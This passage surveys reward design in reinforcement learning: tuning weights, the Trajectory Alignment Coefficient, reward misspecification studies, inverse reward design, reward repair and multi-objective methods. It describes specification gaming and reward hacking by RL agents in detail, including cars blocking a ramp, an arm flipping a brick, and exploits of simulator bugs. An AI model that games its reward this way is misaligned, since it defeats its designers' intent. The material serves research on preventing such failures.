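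All this makes comparisons between algorithms less reliable. If a researcher tunes a reward with a new algorithm and then runs an older one on it, the new algorithm has an advantage. Booth and colleagues point out the same problem in ablation studies, where researchers remove one component of an algorithm to see whether that component helps. If they tuned the reward with the component in place, a lower score without it may only reflect the tuning.

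Researchers usually leave the Hopper and LunarLander rewards unchanged, but they have spent years adjusting algorithms and settings to do well on them. This can overfit the algorithms to those rewards. An algorithm may then do well with Hopper's mix of speed and survival bonus, but less well with a reward newly written for another robot. Hungry Thirsty is too simple to show how large this effect is in continuous control. Testing algorithms on several reasonable rewards for the same robot would be one way to measure it.

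### When tuning is legitimate

Knox and colleagues still defend tuning in two cases. A designer may tune shaping terms, because these are part of the method for solving the task and don't change the task. A designer may also change the true objective after watching a policy, if its behaviour has revealed something about what people want.

In both cases, the designer must write the true objective separately and report results on it. Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the algorithm. Even without the guarantee that potential-based shaping provides, a separate score would show when a policy collects shaping rewards but fails at the task.

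Somebody still has to write the true objective, and there is no generally accepted one for driving. Even progress is hard to measure. If the reward is proportional to the distance covered, a taxi that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest in advance. Most passengers would prefer the second taxi, but no weight on distance can make it score higher than the first.

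Knox and colleagues suggest setting the weights by measuring every outcome in money. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Using such figures would replace tuned weights with published estimates that other people can check, although many outcomes, such as a frightened passenger, have no obvious price.

### A score that needs no training

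Comparing preference orders can also help during tuning if it gives a score instead of a pass or fail. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, proposed such a score, the *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC). A person compares pairs of trajectories and says which is better. The designer calculates the return of each trajectory under the proposed reward, and the TAC measures how well the two sets of preferences agree:

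TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

P is the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs that only the reward rates as equal, and Y is the number that only the person rates as equal. The result is a version of Kendall's tau and ranges from −1 to 1.

Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car that receives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A policy that succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise crashes averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked. Suppose a person thinks a 10% crash risk is unacceptable but agrees with the reward about everything else. The four options (a successful trip, staying parked, a crash and the risky policy) form six pairs, and the person disagrees with the reward only about whether the risky policy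 is better than staying parked. A crash penalty larger than 90 would reverse the reward's ranking of that pair and leave the other five unchanged.

| Return for a crash | Average of the risky policy | P, Q, X | TAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | 4 | 5, 1, 0 | 0.67 |
| −90 | 0 | 5, 0, 1 | 0.91 |
| −100 | −1 | 6, 0, 0 | 1 |

The designer can test a new weight this way without training a policy. Multiplying the reward by a positive constant doesn't affect the score, and neither does potential-based shaping if the trajectories start from the same distribution of states and the task has no fixed end. In a first study, 11 practitioners chose between ready-made rewards for Hungry Thirsty. When they could see the TAC, their rate of picking rewards that produced good policies was 41% higher.

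*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* tested the score with people tuning a reward. Eleven practitioners adjusted LunarLander's eight weights to match the preferences of a domain expert. The expert, one of the researchers, had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. All participants could see the return that their current weights gave each trajectory, and six also saw the TAC. The researchers then trained policies on each final reward and counted how often the craft touched down with at least one leg on the pad.

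| Group | Average success | Individual success rates |
|---|---|---|
| With TAC (6 people) | 63% | 100%, 100%, 99%, 60%, 17%, 0% |
| Without TAC (5 people) | 20% | 99%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 0% |

The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.042, one-sided), but with groups this small it depends on a few people. The TAC group also reported about 30% less mental workload, but it changed the weights almost as often, an average of 44 times compared with 50. The default reward reached 100% under the same training procedure, and only four of the 11 participants came close to that.

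A low TAC reliably predicted failure in this study, as the three rewards that scored below 0.5 never produced a landing on the pad. Two of them rewarded the craft for moving away from the pad, and the third gave 20 points for crashing. A high TAC was less informative, because the eight rewards above 0.6 had success rates from 0 to 100%.

Two participants' rewards suggest that TAC may be a poor guide to whether training succeeds. Both gave 10 points for landing, −10 for crashing, 1 for each leg contact and the same weight for approaching the pad. Training always failed with the reward that had a TAC of 0.68 and always succeeded with the one that had a TAC of 0.62. The failed reward also subtracted 0.1 for every step with an engine on. LunarLander's built-in controller uses roughly 100 full-power steps of the main engine per landing, so the fuel penalty alone would cancel the landing bonus.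 The two rewards also differed slightly in their weights for speed and tilt, so the engine penalty may not be the whole explanation.

Another participant gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and set every other weight to zero. That reward had a TAC of 0.73, among the highest in the study, but trained policies landed on the pad only 17% of the time. The TAC compares finished trajectories, so it can't measure how easily a learner will find the good ones, and a designer still has to train a policy to find out. The researchers then automated the tuning by learning the weights directly from the expert's preferences.

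## What happens when a term is wrong or wrongly weighted

A wrong weight doesn't always lead to wrong behaviour. Pendulum's torque weight could be ten times larger or smaller and the rod would still swing up, but CARLA's collision penalty is so small that a car that crashes can outscore one that stays parked. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) studied when such errors matter. They wrote pairs of rewards, one representing the true objective and the other, the *proxy*, containing a deliberate fault. They then trained policies on the proxy and scored them on the true reward.

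### Nine faulty rewards

Some of the proxies are *misweighted*, meaning that they measure the right quantities but give them the wrong relative weights. Others have what Pan and colleagues call an ontological error, which means they replace one quantity with another that seems to capture the same idea, such as using average speed in place of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures a quantity over too small an area. For example, a city that monitors speed only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

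The table shows what happened to the true score as the policy's neural network grew.

| Task | Fault in the proxy | Kind | True score fell? | Suddenly? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Acceleration penalised too little | Weight | No | |
| Traffic | Lane changes penalised too little | Weight | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commute time | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
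| Blood glucose | Health risk replaces cost | Ontological | Yes | No |
| COVID response | Health cost penalised too little | Weight | No | |
| COVID response | Political cost left out | Ontological | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Smooth movement counts too little | Weight | No | |
| Riverraid | Penalty for shooting included | Ontological | No | |

Traffic and blood glucose are continuous-control tasks, in which the policy sets the acceleration of self-driving cars or a patient's insulin dose. The other two tasks have discrete actions. The COVID policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of restrictions, and Riverraid is an Atari game with 18 possible moves. Four of the five continuous-control proxies did harm, compared with one of the four discrete ones, but nine hand-picked proxies are too few to show that continuous control caused the difference.

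Only one of the four wrong weights did harm when Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network, which is mildly reassuring for designers who tune weights by hand. But when they varied the length of training instead, the proxy that undervalued smooth movement in Riverraid also lowered the true score, after an early period in which the proxy and true scores rose together.

### Why better learners can do worse

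The clearest case is a highway merge in which the policy controls some of the cars, including cars on the ramp, and the proxy rewards the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly, but larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

A made-up example shows why stopping scores higher. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are on the ramp. If the two merge, all 20 cars travel at 17 metres per second. If they stop, the other 18 travel at 20 metres per second, and the average speed is 18 × 20 / 20 = 18 metres per second. Over one kilometre, every trip takes 59 seconds if the two cars merge. If they instead wait for five minutes, the other 18 trips take 50 seconds each, but the average travel time is at least 75 seconds. A stopped car counts as zero in the average speed however long it waits, while its travel time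 can grow without limit.

The small networks scored worse on the proxy and better on the true objective because they had not found the loophole. Pan and colleagues varied the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task, and in four of the nine cases the true score dropped sharply at some size. A designer who tested only small networks would not have seen the drop.

They also varied how precisely the policy could act and what it could observe. In the traffic task, they rounded each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. Finer steps left the proxy score about the same but lowered the true score. In the COVID task, more testing gave the policy better information about infections, and the true score tended to fall slightly.

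The proxies seemed reasonable, since proxy and true returns over 30 episodes were positively correlated in most of the cases tested, even for fully trained policies. The exception was average speed in the merge task, where the correlation was negative. But a positive correlation only describes behaviour the policy already produces, and training can move the policy towards behaviour where the two returns diverge.

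Pan and colleagues therefore tried to detect bad policies without the true reward. Their detectors compare a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy in the same situations. A detector's score is the probability that it rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing gives 50%. One detector scored 88.9% on a traffic task but only 45.2% on the COVID task. Another scored 88.1% on the COVID task and 57.1% on a different traffic task. No detector did well on every task, though the scores are rough because each test set contained only 10 to 23 policies.

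### The arm that turned the brick over

The best-known case in robotics comes from *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017). A simulated arm had to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. The policy set nine joint velocities, six in the arm and three in the fingers, and each episode lasted 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds. The policy learned nothing when rewarded only for stacking, so the researchers added rewards for intermediate stages.

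| Stage | Condition | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | Depends on the distance from the fingers to the first brick | 0 to 0.125 |
| Reach | The grip point is in a box around the first brick | 0.125 |
| Grasp | The first brick is at least 3 cm above the table | 0.25 |
| Carry | Depends on the held brick's distance from its place on the second brick | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| Stack | The bricks are stacked | 1 |

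In an earlier version, the grasping reward used the wrong reference point on the brick. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) identifies this point as the brick's bottom face. The arm flipped the brick over, which raised the bottom face, and collected the grasping reward without picking anything up. In the table by Popov and colleagues, the reward is a fixed amount above a threshold, so the arm gained nothing by raising the brick further, although the description in *Specification gaming* may suggest that the reward grew with height.

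The published table contains the repaired condition, a requirement on the brick's height that, according to its description, only a held brick can meet. Popov and colleagues don't describe the repair in any more detail. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a fuller definition of success would also require the brick's top face to be above its bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the other brick.

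A grasping reward of 0.25 on all 150 steps adds up to 37.5, and even if the flipped brick also earned the full carrying reward, the total would be 75. Policies that stacked reliably had returns above 100, so if the faulty version used the same weights, flipping the brick was never the best policy, even under the faulty reward. The wrong reference point created an easy source of reward on the way to a larger one, and the learner settled there.

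Popov and colleagues mention two more failures. In one, the arm gripped the brick in a way that made stacking impossible. In the other, it held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. Suppose the gap between the two rewards lasts k steps and the bricks then stay stacked for m steps. Holding on earns 0.25(k + m) and stacking earns m, so stacking is better if m is greater than k/3. With a gap of nine steps, stacking breaks even after the bricks have been stacked for three steps. Here too the weights favoured the right behaviour, but the learner had to give up reward at first to discover it.

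### Falling towers and cartwheels

Measuring the wrong point on a body also caused problems in simulated locomotion. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers who evolve virtual creatures. They breed the creatures with the highest fitness scores, which serve the same purpose as the return.

In 1994 Karl Sims scored creatures on their average ground speed over ten seconds. They evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over. If a 10-metre tower tips over its base, its centre moves 5 metres horizontally, so it scores 0.5 metres per second without walking. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before scoring began.

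Krcah wanted creatures that jump, and first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some creatures grew tall instead of jumping. He then scored the height of whichever block had started lowest. This produced a creature with a large head on a long pole, which fell head first and swung its foot into the air. Like the brick reward, the second score failed because turning the body over raises the chosen part.

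Zhang, Rajan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, used automatic search to tune the settings of an existing algorithm on Half-Cheetah, a standard benchmark with a two-legged runner, without changing the reward. Some of the tuned agents scored so highly that MuJoCo's calculations overflowed. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, report that the robot had learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel and to chain cartwheels together, which built up more speed than running.

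Cartwheels are a legitimate way to score, because the reward increases with forward speed and has no term for posture. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* (2020) reports a related problem, that Half-Cheetah tended to turn upside down as it sped up. The paper addresses this by giving the body's tilt more weight and ending the run when the tilt passes 90 degrees. The overflow is a separate fault that makes any later scores meaningless, even if cartwheels are acceptable.

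### Wrong reward, simulator bug or stuck learner

If a video shows a robot lying on the floor, the cause may be a faulty reward, a faulty simulator or a learner that stopped improving too early. Each problem needs a different fix, so it helps to run a few tests before changing any weights.

| Cause | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong reward | Calculate the return of the intended behaviour and compare | The observed behaviour scores higher, also in a more accurate simulation |
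| Simulator bug | Run the policy with a smaller time step or another physics engine, and read the log | The high score disappears, or the log contains warnings |
| Stuck learner | Compare returns, then start training episodes partway through the intended behaviour | The intended behaviour scores higher, and the learner now finds it |

Comparing returns requires an example of the intended behaviour, which can come from a demonstration, a hand-written controller or another trained policy. The comparison should use the same discount factor as training. By this test, a hopper that stands still is stuck, because steady hopping would have a far higher return. In the merge task, stopping on the ramp has a higher return than merging, so more training would make the problem worse.

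Popov and colleagues found that an arm rewarded only for stacking made no progress from the normal starting position, because the learner never reached the reward by chance. They then kept the same reward but started episodes at random points along the path of a policy that could already stack. Every training run learned the task within a million steps, which showed that the sparse reward described the task correctly.

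A high return alone doesn't show whether the reward is wrong or the simulator has a bug, because either can let the observed behaviour outscore the intended one. Lehman and colleagues describe soft robots that evolved to have very few cells because the simulator used larger time steps for smaller bodies. Their lowest cells sank into the ground between steps, and the simulator's corrective push drove them along. A smaller time step would have removed this spurious energy. Sims's swimmers gained energy from integration errors, which they built up by twitching small body parts quickly.

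A policy's score can drop under a smaller time step because of a bug or because the policy depends on the timing it trained with. Comparing the energy the motors supply with the energy the body gains is a useful second check. For Half-Cheetah, the log was enough to show a bug because it contained a MuJoCo warning about a "huge value" and an unstable simulation.

Krakovna and colleagues argue that simulator bugs are also misspecification, because the designer assumed the wrong physics. This is a fair point about real-world tasks, where software and equipment also have flaws. In a benchmark, however, simulator bugs and reward errors still need different fixes. A penalty for twitching would stop one exploit but leave the bug for the next policy to exploit. The two causes can also combine, as they did with the cartwheels and probably with the flipped brick.

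### Inverse reward design

All these repairs come after someone has seen the failure. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed a way for a robot to act sensibly in situations the designer never considered. The robot treats the written weights as evidence about the true ones, assuming only that the designer chose weights that lead to good behaviour in the training environment.

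Let w̃ be the written weights and w a candidate for the true weights. The robot first works out how it would behave in the training environment under w̃, and records the average total of each feature, such as the number of grass cells it crosses. Call these totals φ̃. The probability of each candidate is then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written weights, and w·φ̃ is the return that the resulting behaviour would earn if w were the true weights. β expresses how reliable the designer is. Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the rewards the designer might have written, so giving every behaviour a high return does not make a candidate w more probable.

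If the training environment has no lava, every behaviour there crosses zero lava cells, so the lava weight is multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the probabilities for the lava weight do not change. The robot learns how the designer trades grass against distance, and the unchanged probabilities show that it has learned nothing about lava. Likewise, it would learn little about Pendulum's torque weight, which hardly affects the swing-up.

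The robot then has to plan under this uncertainty, and averaging over it isn't enough. In one example, each step subtracts 1 point, and lava is worth +10 or −10 with equal probability. A direct path takes ten steps and crosses one lava cell, and a detour takes 14 steps.

| Path | If lava is +10 | If lava is −10 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | −20 | −10 | −20 |
| Detour | −14 | −14 | −14 | −14 |

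A robot that maximises its average reward across the candidate weights drives through the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore sampled candidate weights and had the robot choose the path with the highest worst-case reward across the sample. Picking the worst-case weights separately at each step worked better than picking one set for the whole path.

Inverse Reward Design tested its method in Lavaland, a grid of dirt and grass with a target to reach. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. In one version, the robot could recognise lava but the written reward had no meaningful weight for it. In another, two sensors gave matching readings during training, but lava registered as the target on one and as grass on the other. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava less often than robots that optimised the written reward as given.

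In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor, only 50 raw measurements of each cell. The method still worked well when the written reward was a linear function of those measurements. It did worse when the reward relied on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and the target, because the classifier could misclassify lava as the target before any reasoning about rewards began.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar also avoids an unexpected pot of gold. The method also has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards, which takes little computation on a grid but a lot for a hopping robot, and it fails if no candidate resembles the true reward. No people took part in the experiment, so it doesn't test whether designers make the kind of errors the formula assumes.

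A more basic limit is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward works in the training environment, and addresses failures that appear in new ones. In the cases above, the arm flipped its brick and the cars blocked the ramp during training.

Later work relaxed some of the requirements. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment, rather than find one set of weights that works in all of them, and combines these rewards into one estimate of the true weights. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) requires only approximate Bayesian inference over the possible true rewards.

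### Repairing a reward with comparisons

For rewards that fail in training, the most thoroughly tested of the recent repairs comes from Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Their method keeps the written reward and adds a learned correction g:

new reward = written reward + g

The method first trains a policy on the current reward. A person then compares that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human demonstrations. A neural network learns g from these comparisons, and the cycle repeats.

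If the written reward ranks blocking the ramp above merging and the person disagrees, g can either raise the score for merging or lower the score for blocking. The training objective favours lowering the score for blocking, on the assumption that designers mostly err by rewarding something too much. It also favours keeping g close to zero wherever the written reward already ranks a pair correctly. Both preferences weaken over successive rounds, so the data can override them.

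Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the traffic, COVID and glucose tasks from Pan and colleagues' study and on a small gridworld. With the same number of comparisons, it matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from scratch, in all four environments. The final policies also outperformed the reference policies. One alternative, which Cao and colleagues proposed in 2025 for robotic manipulation, also adds a learned correction but doesn't use a reference policy to find the errors. It did worse on these tasks, where the written reward starts out badly wrong.

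In the glucose task, whether a policy counts as reward hacking depends on which objective is treated as the true one. Pan and colleagues used health risk as the proxy and cost as the true objective, taking the viewpoint of a patient who can't afford much insulin. They priced an emergency visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so preventing one visit pays for about 4,200 units, but the larger network's treatment still cost more overall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead treated cost as the faulty proxy for health, so a low-insulin policy could count as a success in the first study and as reward hacking in theirs.

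The comparisons came from a program that sampled answers using the true reward, not from people. A glucose episode covers 20 days in 5,760 five-minute steps, and a doctor might find it hard to say which of two such records is better. Training for longer on the repaired reward gave equal or better results in the traffic and COVID tasks, but performance eventually declined in the glucose task. The method is guaranteed to produce a policy at least as good as the reference policy once the policy stops changing, but this assumes error-free comparisons of all the relevant pairs.

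Two papers from 2026 aim to limit reward hacking with less feedback. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* uses Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking, in which the proxy correlates with the true reward on the states a reference policy visits, but optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. The paper argues that the earlier remedy of penalising departures from the reference policy gives only a weak guarantee for the worst proxy that fits the correlation. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* instead proposes weakening learning updates wherever the written reward is likely to be wrong, which helps only if the learner can identify those cases.

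A designer who knows the exploit can forbid it directly. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained on a faulty cleaning reward found two ways to game it. The researchers then trained the agent with a separate constraint that limited both exploits. The final policy used neither and recovered much of the true performance. The task is a small gridworld, and the constraint covers only exploits already found.

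## Hopper and LunarLander with separate objectives: what a weighted sum cannot select

A repaired weighted-sum reward is still a single number to maximise. Multi-objective reinforcement learning instead gives the learner a separate reward for each objective after each step, and someone decides how to trade them off, often after training. MO-Gymnasium, which the Farama Foundation also maintains, offers many Gymnasium tasks in this form. According to its *Release Notes*, the tasks have no predefined weights, so that users can choose their own compromise.

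### What the two tasks return

MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper* page lists three rewards: forward speed, jump height and control cost. According to the page, weights of 1, 0 and 0.001 recover the original Hopper.

The page doesn't mention the survival bonus. If none of the three rewards contained it, the weighted sum would be v − 0.001 · ‖a‖², which is a different task. Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues (2026), in *Momba*, use a Hopper with the same three objectives and add the bonus to each of them, as does *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making Via Offline Multi-Objective RL* (2023). If MO-Gymnasium does the same, its weights give

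1 · (v + 1) + 0 · (height + 1) + 0.001 · (−‖a‖² + 1) = v + 1.001 − 0.001 · ‖a‖²

This gives one point too many over a full episode, so the match to the original is close but not exact. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Hopper-2D* page describes a version that includes the control cost in the other two rewards. With that version, weights of 1 and 0 would recover the original exactly.

Adding the bonus to every objective also prevents users from reducing it. Most multi-objective methods use weights that add up to 1, so the hopper always earns 1 point per step for staying upright. But if the weight on speed falls from 1 to 0.5, staying upright for a step becomes worth as much as moving at 2 metres per second, instead of 1.

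MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander* page lists four rewards for LunarLander: the landing outcome (+100 or −100), the shaping reward, the main engine's fuel use, and the side engines' fuel use. *On Generalization Across Environments In Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew, 2025) gives their weights in the original task as 1, 1, 0.3 and 0.03.

The shaping reward still contains its own hand-chosen weights. Only this reward favours the pad, so a user who sets its weight to zero accepts a landing anywhere.

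### Pareto-optimal policies

With several scores, two policies may have no clear order. One policy *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is *Pareto-optimal*, and the scores of all such policies form the *Pareto front*. Suppose a hopper has only four policies to choose from, with made-up returns for speed and height:

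| Policy | Speed | Height | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 10 | 0 | Yes |
| Bound | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Jump on the spot | 0 | 10 | Yes |
| Stumble | 3 | 2 | No, bounding dominates it |

Nobody who values both objectives would choose to stumble. The choice between the other three depends on what the user wants.

### A policy that no weights select

If w is the weight on speed and 1 − w the weight on height, running scores 10w, jumping scores 10(1 − w), and bounding scores 4 for every w. Bounding is best only if 10w ≤ 4 and 10(1 − w) ≤ 4, but no weight satisfies both, since the first requires w ≤ 0.4 and the second requires w ≥ 0.6.

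Running and jumping tie at 5 when the weights are equal. Lowering the speed weight w from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the best behavior from running to jumping. A designer who lowers the speed weight slightly because the hopper runs too much may therefore get a hopper that doesn't run at all, and no weight in between gives a compromise. Changing units doesn't help. If all speed scores double, the tie moves to w = 1/3, where bounding still scores only 5.3, against 6.7 for running and jumping.

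Weights can select the middle policy if it scores more than 5 on both objectives, but the range may be narrow.

| Scores of the middle policy | Speed weights that select it |
|---|---|
| (4, 4) | None |
| (5.1, 5.1) | 0.49 to 0.51 |
| (6, 6) | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| (8, 8) | 0.2 to 0.8 |

This is one reason hand-tuned rewards are brittle. Where the front bends inwards or is nearly straight, a small change in a weight can produce very different behaviour. Behaviour changes gradually with the weight where the front bulges outwards, as it probably does for effort and arrival time in Reacher.

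Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, tested a weighted sum on a small grid in which a submarine looks for treasure. More distant treasures are worth more, and each step subtracts a point. Their version has ten Pareto-optimal solutions on a front that bends inwards. They trained with 11 weightings, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and the weighted sum found only the two solutions at the ends of the front.

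They also tried the *Chebyshev rule*, which picks the option whose largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point is smallest. With equal weights and an ideal of (10, 10), the largest shortfall is 0.5 × 10 = 5 for both running and jumping and 0.5 × 6 = 3 for bounding, so the rule picks bounding. In the experiment, however, the Chebyshev rule found only three solutions, while Pareto Q-learning, which tracks all undominated returns instead of combining them, found nine. On a second grid with three objectives, the weighted sum did better than the Chebyshev rule, so a nonlinear rule isn't always better. This may be partly because the learner applied the rule to its estimates for each action, and nonlinear scores don't add up over steps as weighted sums do.

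### Alternating between the extremes

The example has a weakness, because a user can switch between policies. Tossing a coin before each episode to choose between running and jumping gives an average of (5, 5), which dominates (4, 4). But each episode still scores either (10, 0) or (0, 10).

Whether this matters depends on when the user judges the result. Suppose the user cares only about whichever of the two scores is lower.

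| Behaviour | Lower of the two averages | Average of the lower score per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 5 | 0 |
| Bound | 4 | 4 |

Teoh and colleagues call the first criterion *scalarised expected return* and the second *expected scalarised return*. The first applies to a warehouse that adds up a month's deliveries and electricity use, since it loses nothing by alternating between a fast policy and a frugal one. If a patient needs both pain relief and tolerable side effects, the second applies, because a good result for a different patient does not compensate them.

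A hopper might reach (5, 5) within a single episode by running for the first half and jumping for the second, if its policy can depend on which half it is in. The submarine can't do this because it collects only one treasure per episode.

As Teoh and colleagues report, Lu and colleagues proved in 2023 that if policies may choose actions at random, the achievable average returns form a convex set. The front then has no inward bends, and they conclude that weighted sums are no obstacle to approximating it. That conclusion holds for average returns, but it doesn't make the weights easier to tune. At equal weights, running, jumping and every mixture of the two score 5, so the reward doesn't favor a mixture. At any other weights, either running alone or jumping alone scores highest.

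Lu and colleagues' algorithm, CAPQL, addresses this by adding a small bonus for random action choices. The bonus curves the straight parts of the front, so each weighting has its own best policy. Štafa and colleagues, who build on CAPQL, still found gaps in the fronts for two other robots, which they attribute to the weighted sum.

### Training first and choosing afterwards

Multi-objective methods usually train a range of policies and let the user choose one later. Some train a separate network for each trade-off. Others train a single network that takes the objective weights as an extra input, so the user can change the trade-off without retraining.

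Researchers often compare sets of policies by *hypervolume*, the area or volume, measured from a fixed reference point, of all scores that at least one policy in the set matches or beats. Štafa and colleagues trained five methods on Hopper, with 500-step episodes and ten training runs per method. Their own method, Momba, is CAPQL with a more modern network.

| Method | Policies | Training steps (millions) | Hypervolume, speed and height (×10⁷) | Hypervolume, with effort added (×10¹⁰) |
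|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momba | One network | 1 | 1.81 | 2.95 |
| PGMORL | Separate networks | 48 or 120 | 1.53 | 2.68 |
| GPI-LS | One network | 0.2 | 1.35 | 2.07 |
| CAPQL | One network | 1 | 1.21 | 1.68 |
| DPMORL | Separate networks | 10 | 0.88 | 1.12 |

With two objectives, Momba's hypervolume is 18% larger than PGMORL's, with about a fiftieth of the training. Most of Momba's gain over CAPQL came from the network and from predicting a distribution of returns instead of an average. GPI-LS trained for fewer steps because it is very slow to run. DPMORL is the only one of the five that doesn't assume a weighted sum, but its result is weak evidence about nonlinear rules because Štafa and colleagues couldn't reproduce the performance reported in the DPMORL paper.

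These numbers are hard to compare between papers. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) reports a hypervolume of up to 3.89 × 10¹⁰ for a three-objective Hopper, more than any method in the table, but the tasks may differ in their details. A set of solutions can also have a high hypervolume while missing the compromises between objectives. In the submarine task, the two extremes alone reached 97% of the full front's hypervolume.

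A second common score, *expected utility*, averages the best available weighted return over many weightings. Momba scored 3,120 on the three-objective Hopper. The effort objective starts at 5 points per step, including the survival bonus, so a hopper that stands still with almost no torque earns about 2,500 for effort and 500 on each of the other two objectives. This gives it an expected utility of about 1,170, more than a third of Momba's.

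Choosing afterwards can also help a user who has a fixed reward in mind. Teoh and colleagues trained several methods on hoppers with randomly varied body masses, joint damping and floor friction, then tested them on six versions. Several multi-objective methods beat SAC, a standard single-objective algorithm, on the very reward that SAC had trained on. On a normal floor, the best policy in one such set had a high weight on speed and leaned forward. On a slippery floor, the best one put more weight on height and stayed upright. The comparison took the best result from each set, and SAC got as many attempts, but a real user would have to work out which weights suit a new floor. (Their formula also gives speed a weight of 1.5, whereas Gymnasium uses 1.)

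Training a set of policies takes longer than training one. In *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2026) reduce the effort by starting with policies that were each trained on a single objective, then using their stored experience to train policies that compromise between the objectives. According to the abstract, this takes 0.001% of the new samples that established methods need. According to the introduction, other methods need up to 1,000 times as many samples, which would make the figure 0.1%. Both figures exclude the samples used to train the original policies.

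In *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) train one network on recorded data from several robots. It accepts preferences as numbers or as phrases such as "run economically". With a phrase, the user doesn't have to choose weights, but the network determines how the phrase is interpreted.

### Can one reward express any goal?

A weighted sum can miss a policy that somebody wants, but another kind of single reward might still select it. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, 2022) gives the exact conditions a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, but neither confirms nor refutes it. The first four conditions below come from standard utility theory, and the fifth concerns time.

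| Condition | Meaning | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Any two outcomes have an order or tie | "I can't compare comfort with safety" |
| Transitivity | Preferences don't go in circles | A over B, B over C, C over A |
| Continuity | A small enough risk is worth taking for a gain | "No speed justifies any risk of a crash" |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third one keeps their order | A coin toss between two equally good policies is better than either |
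| Consistency over time | Putting the same step before two futures keeps their order and scales the difference by the discount factor | "After running, I prefer jumping; after jumping, I prefer running" |

The two users in the coin-toss example break different conditions. The user who judges averages gives running and jumping the same rating, 0, but rates a coin toss between them at 5, which violates independence. No single reward can express that preference, because if running and jumping have equal returns, a coin toss between them has the same expected return.

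The user who judges each episode violates consistency over time, since a hopper that has so far only run should now jump. This is easier to fix, because if the state includes each objective's total so far, an end-of-episode reward equal to the lower total expresses the preference exactly.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward if the reward can depend only on the current situation, not on history. It also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward of this kind or establish that none exists. For example, a robot visits two rooms once each and presses button A or B in each, and a policy is acceptable only if it presses different buttons in the two rooms. AB and BA together collect each room's reward for A and for B, and so do AA and BB. The two pairs therefore have the same total reward, so AB and BA can't both outscore AA and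 BB.

Two separate rewards solve the problem. One counts presses of A, the other counts presses of B, and a policy is acceptable if both totals are at least 1. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any chosen set of deterministic policies (policies that never act at random), some set of rewards can characterise it.

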